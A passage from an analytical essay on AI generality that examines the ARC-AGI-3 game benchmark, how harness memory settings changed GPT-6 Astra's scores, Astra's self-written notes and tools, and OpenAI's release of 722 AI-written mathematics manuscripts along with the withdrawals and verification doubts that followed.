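Hendrycks and colleagues mostly test abilities separately. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing whether a system can use several of them together. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and carrying out the plan. These match almost exactly the problems the person with the strange machine had to solve.

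The designers avoided anything that would reward outside knowledge. The games have no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Players need only basic concepts, such as objects that persist, simple shapes, gravity and characters that pursue goals. Each game combines several rules, and later levels require players to use what they learned in earlier ones.

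Each game also had to be new. As a practical test, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions joined end to end. This rule is quite loose. If each solution takes 1,000 lines, two games could have 900 lines in common and still pass, because a program that solved both would take 1,100 lines, more than half of 2,000.

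Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that people can solve every game, it doesn't mean that every person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

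The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the system took a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. With h = 10, a system that took 20 actions would score 25%, and one that took 50 would score 4%. In official tests, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human median. Later levels count for more.

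### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions and 99.9% under conditions closer to how OpenAI runs its own products.

A system needs all four abilities to clear a level, so its score can rise steeply while each ability improves steadily. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, a leap in the scores doesn't prove that any one ability appeared suddenly.

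The two scores for Astra come from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game gets too long, this harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

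| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

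The amount of reasoning mattered a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Adapter. More reasoning didn't consistently help with the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which that harness keeps. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the harnesses. Astra with no hidden reasoning had little to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% with the Standard harness to 96.7% with the Adapter. The rest of the improvement presumably came from a better record of the game.

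OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The foundation's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it had a reason to recommend them, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support its finding.

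Better memory doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the better memory, even though Sol was playing the easier public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, both with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

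### Whether better memory counts as outside help

The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. In early tests, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that people had supplied part of the intelligence, and that their help didn't carry over to other games. It therefore keeps results from such harnesses off its official leaderboard. It also tries to discount systems that developers have trained on large numbers of similar games, though outsiders can't easily detect such training.

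The Adapter is a different kind of help, because nothing in it is specific to games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. People also remember what they were thinking one move ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses everything after each move except a written note. The foundation still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, but it now publishes both scores.

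The Adapter is a general method for solving one core problem, short-term memory, and engineers added it without changing the model's weights. Better memory could not have produced scores near 100% if the model had still lacked the four abilities. This is strong evidence that repairing one part of a system separately can greatly improve the whole. It counts against the claim that neural networks alone are enough if "alone" rules out every kind of harness, but it doesn't show that domain-specific solutions are needed.

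The Adapter doesn't provide the ability that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing. Its memory lasts for one game, and Astra's weights don't change during it. A person who has played twenty of these games will probably play the next one better, whereas Astra starts again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the Adapter another capability contortion. The games take people minutes rather than weeks, so the test can't measure how much this weakness matters.

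### Astra's notes and tools

Astra's notes suggest how it kept track of the four problems together. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where things were, which rules it had worked out and what it still planned to do. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. In another, it noted the turn, where the player was, which way it faced and what it was carrying. ARC Prize says other models had done something similar, but less precisely.

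This is the kind of explicit symbolic reasoning that supporters of hybrid systems recommend, but the network produced the symbols itself. Unlike the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, Astra wrote down rules that people can read and check against the game, although its notes may not include everything it used to choose a move.

The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its research partners that let the model write and run programs. Astra wrote different tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for plans. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs are domain-specific solutions, but no person had to design them.

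Astra's work on the maze also makes joint and separate solutions look less opposed. It solved the maze part by part, but the same system could identify where its predictions failed, determine what was missing, and fit the new part to the old ones. People do that work themselves when they patch an AI system. The human testers had no programming tools, so we can't compare their results directly with Astra's.

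With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model had worked out how a game behaves, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Astra was much more expensive than people, however. If the test set still had the 55 games it had in the spring, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers around $13 per attempt.

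### What the foundation changed its mind about

In March, the foundation wrote that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", although the training now covered chains of reasoning as well as answers. In September, it said Astra had met the challenge of building models of cause and effect efficiently and reaching goals without specific instructions. It called this "meaningful progress towards generalization". These judgements are hard to reconcile unless something important changed in those six months, and the foundation describes Astra as a step change.

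The foundation still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it. Mike Knoop, its co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. Unlike real life, the games have a narrow format and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

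The games are also a limited test of goal-setting. The designer of each game had already chosen how to win it, so Astra had to discover that goal but never had to decide which goals were worth having.

Outside the games, Astra's abilities were still uneven. TNW reports that in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Astra made up far fewer answers than its predecessor on one knowledge test but did worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi similarly considered GPT-6.2 Astra, released later in 2026, more intelligent but less useful in many ways. If OpenAI had found a single solution to the core problems, we would expect fewer such declines.

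### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Research is a harder test than the games because nobody knows the answer in advance, or whether anyone can find one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

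The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. If even a few of the major claims are correct, it will be hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have written.

It is uncertain how many of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts will prove correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours, one because a sign error had invalidated an argument and two because they depended on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes revisions to 14 more, which corrected proofs, statements and citations. These 17 manuscripts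 are only 2.4% of the total, but they include only the problems that OpenAI itself noticed in a day. A company representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI did not endorse the findings at the time of the release.

OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. When a proof passes Lean's check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and decide whether the result is important. They also want proofs they can learn from. According to a mathematician cited in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, a senior colleague found one of the manuscripts so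 hard to follow that he would have rejected it from a journal immediately.

OpenAI's figures don't give a clear success rate. There is about one group of results for every eleven problems, but a group may contain partial answers, and OpenAI chose what to publish.

OpenAI also gave the model its problems. A good problem states a goal and defines success exactly, which is much of what the person with the strange machine had to find out. The model had to explore possible arguments and plan a proof, but it didn't have to ask what was worth proving. Inventing new concepts and asking new questions is close to what Benson-Tilsen means by originating ideas, and mathematicians value it at least as highly as answering old questions. In *AI #197*, thezvi mentions another OpenAI paper that may have built new theory instead of only solving an existing problem, but a dispute over which earlier work it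 should have cited makes its originality less certain.

Most research outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean. No program can check whether a question is interesting or whether an experiment answers it, and researchers often disagree about this. Verifiable rewards are therefore much less useful for training models to do such work.
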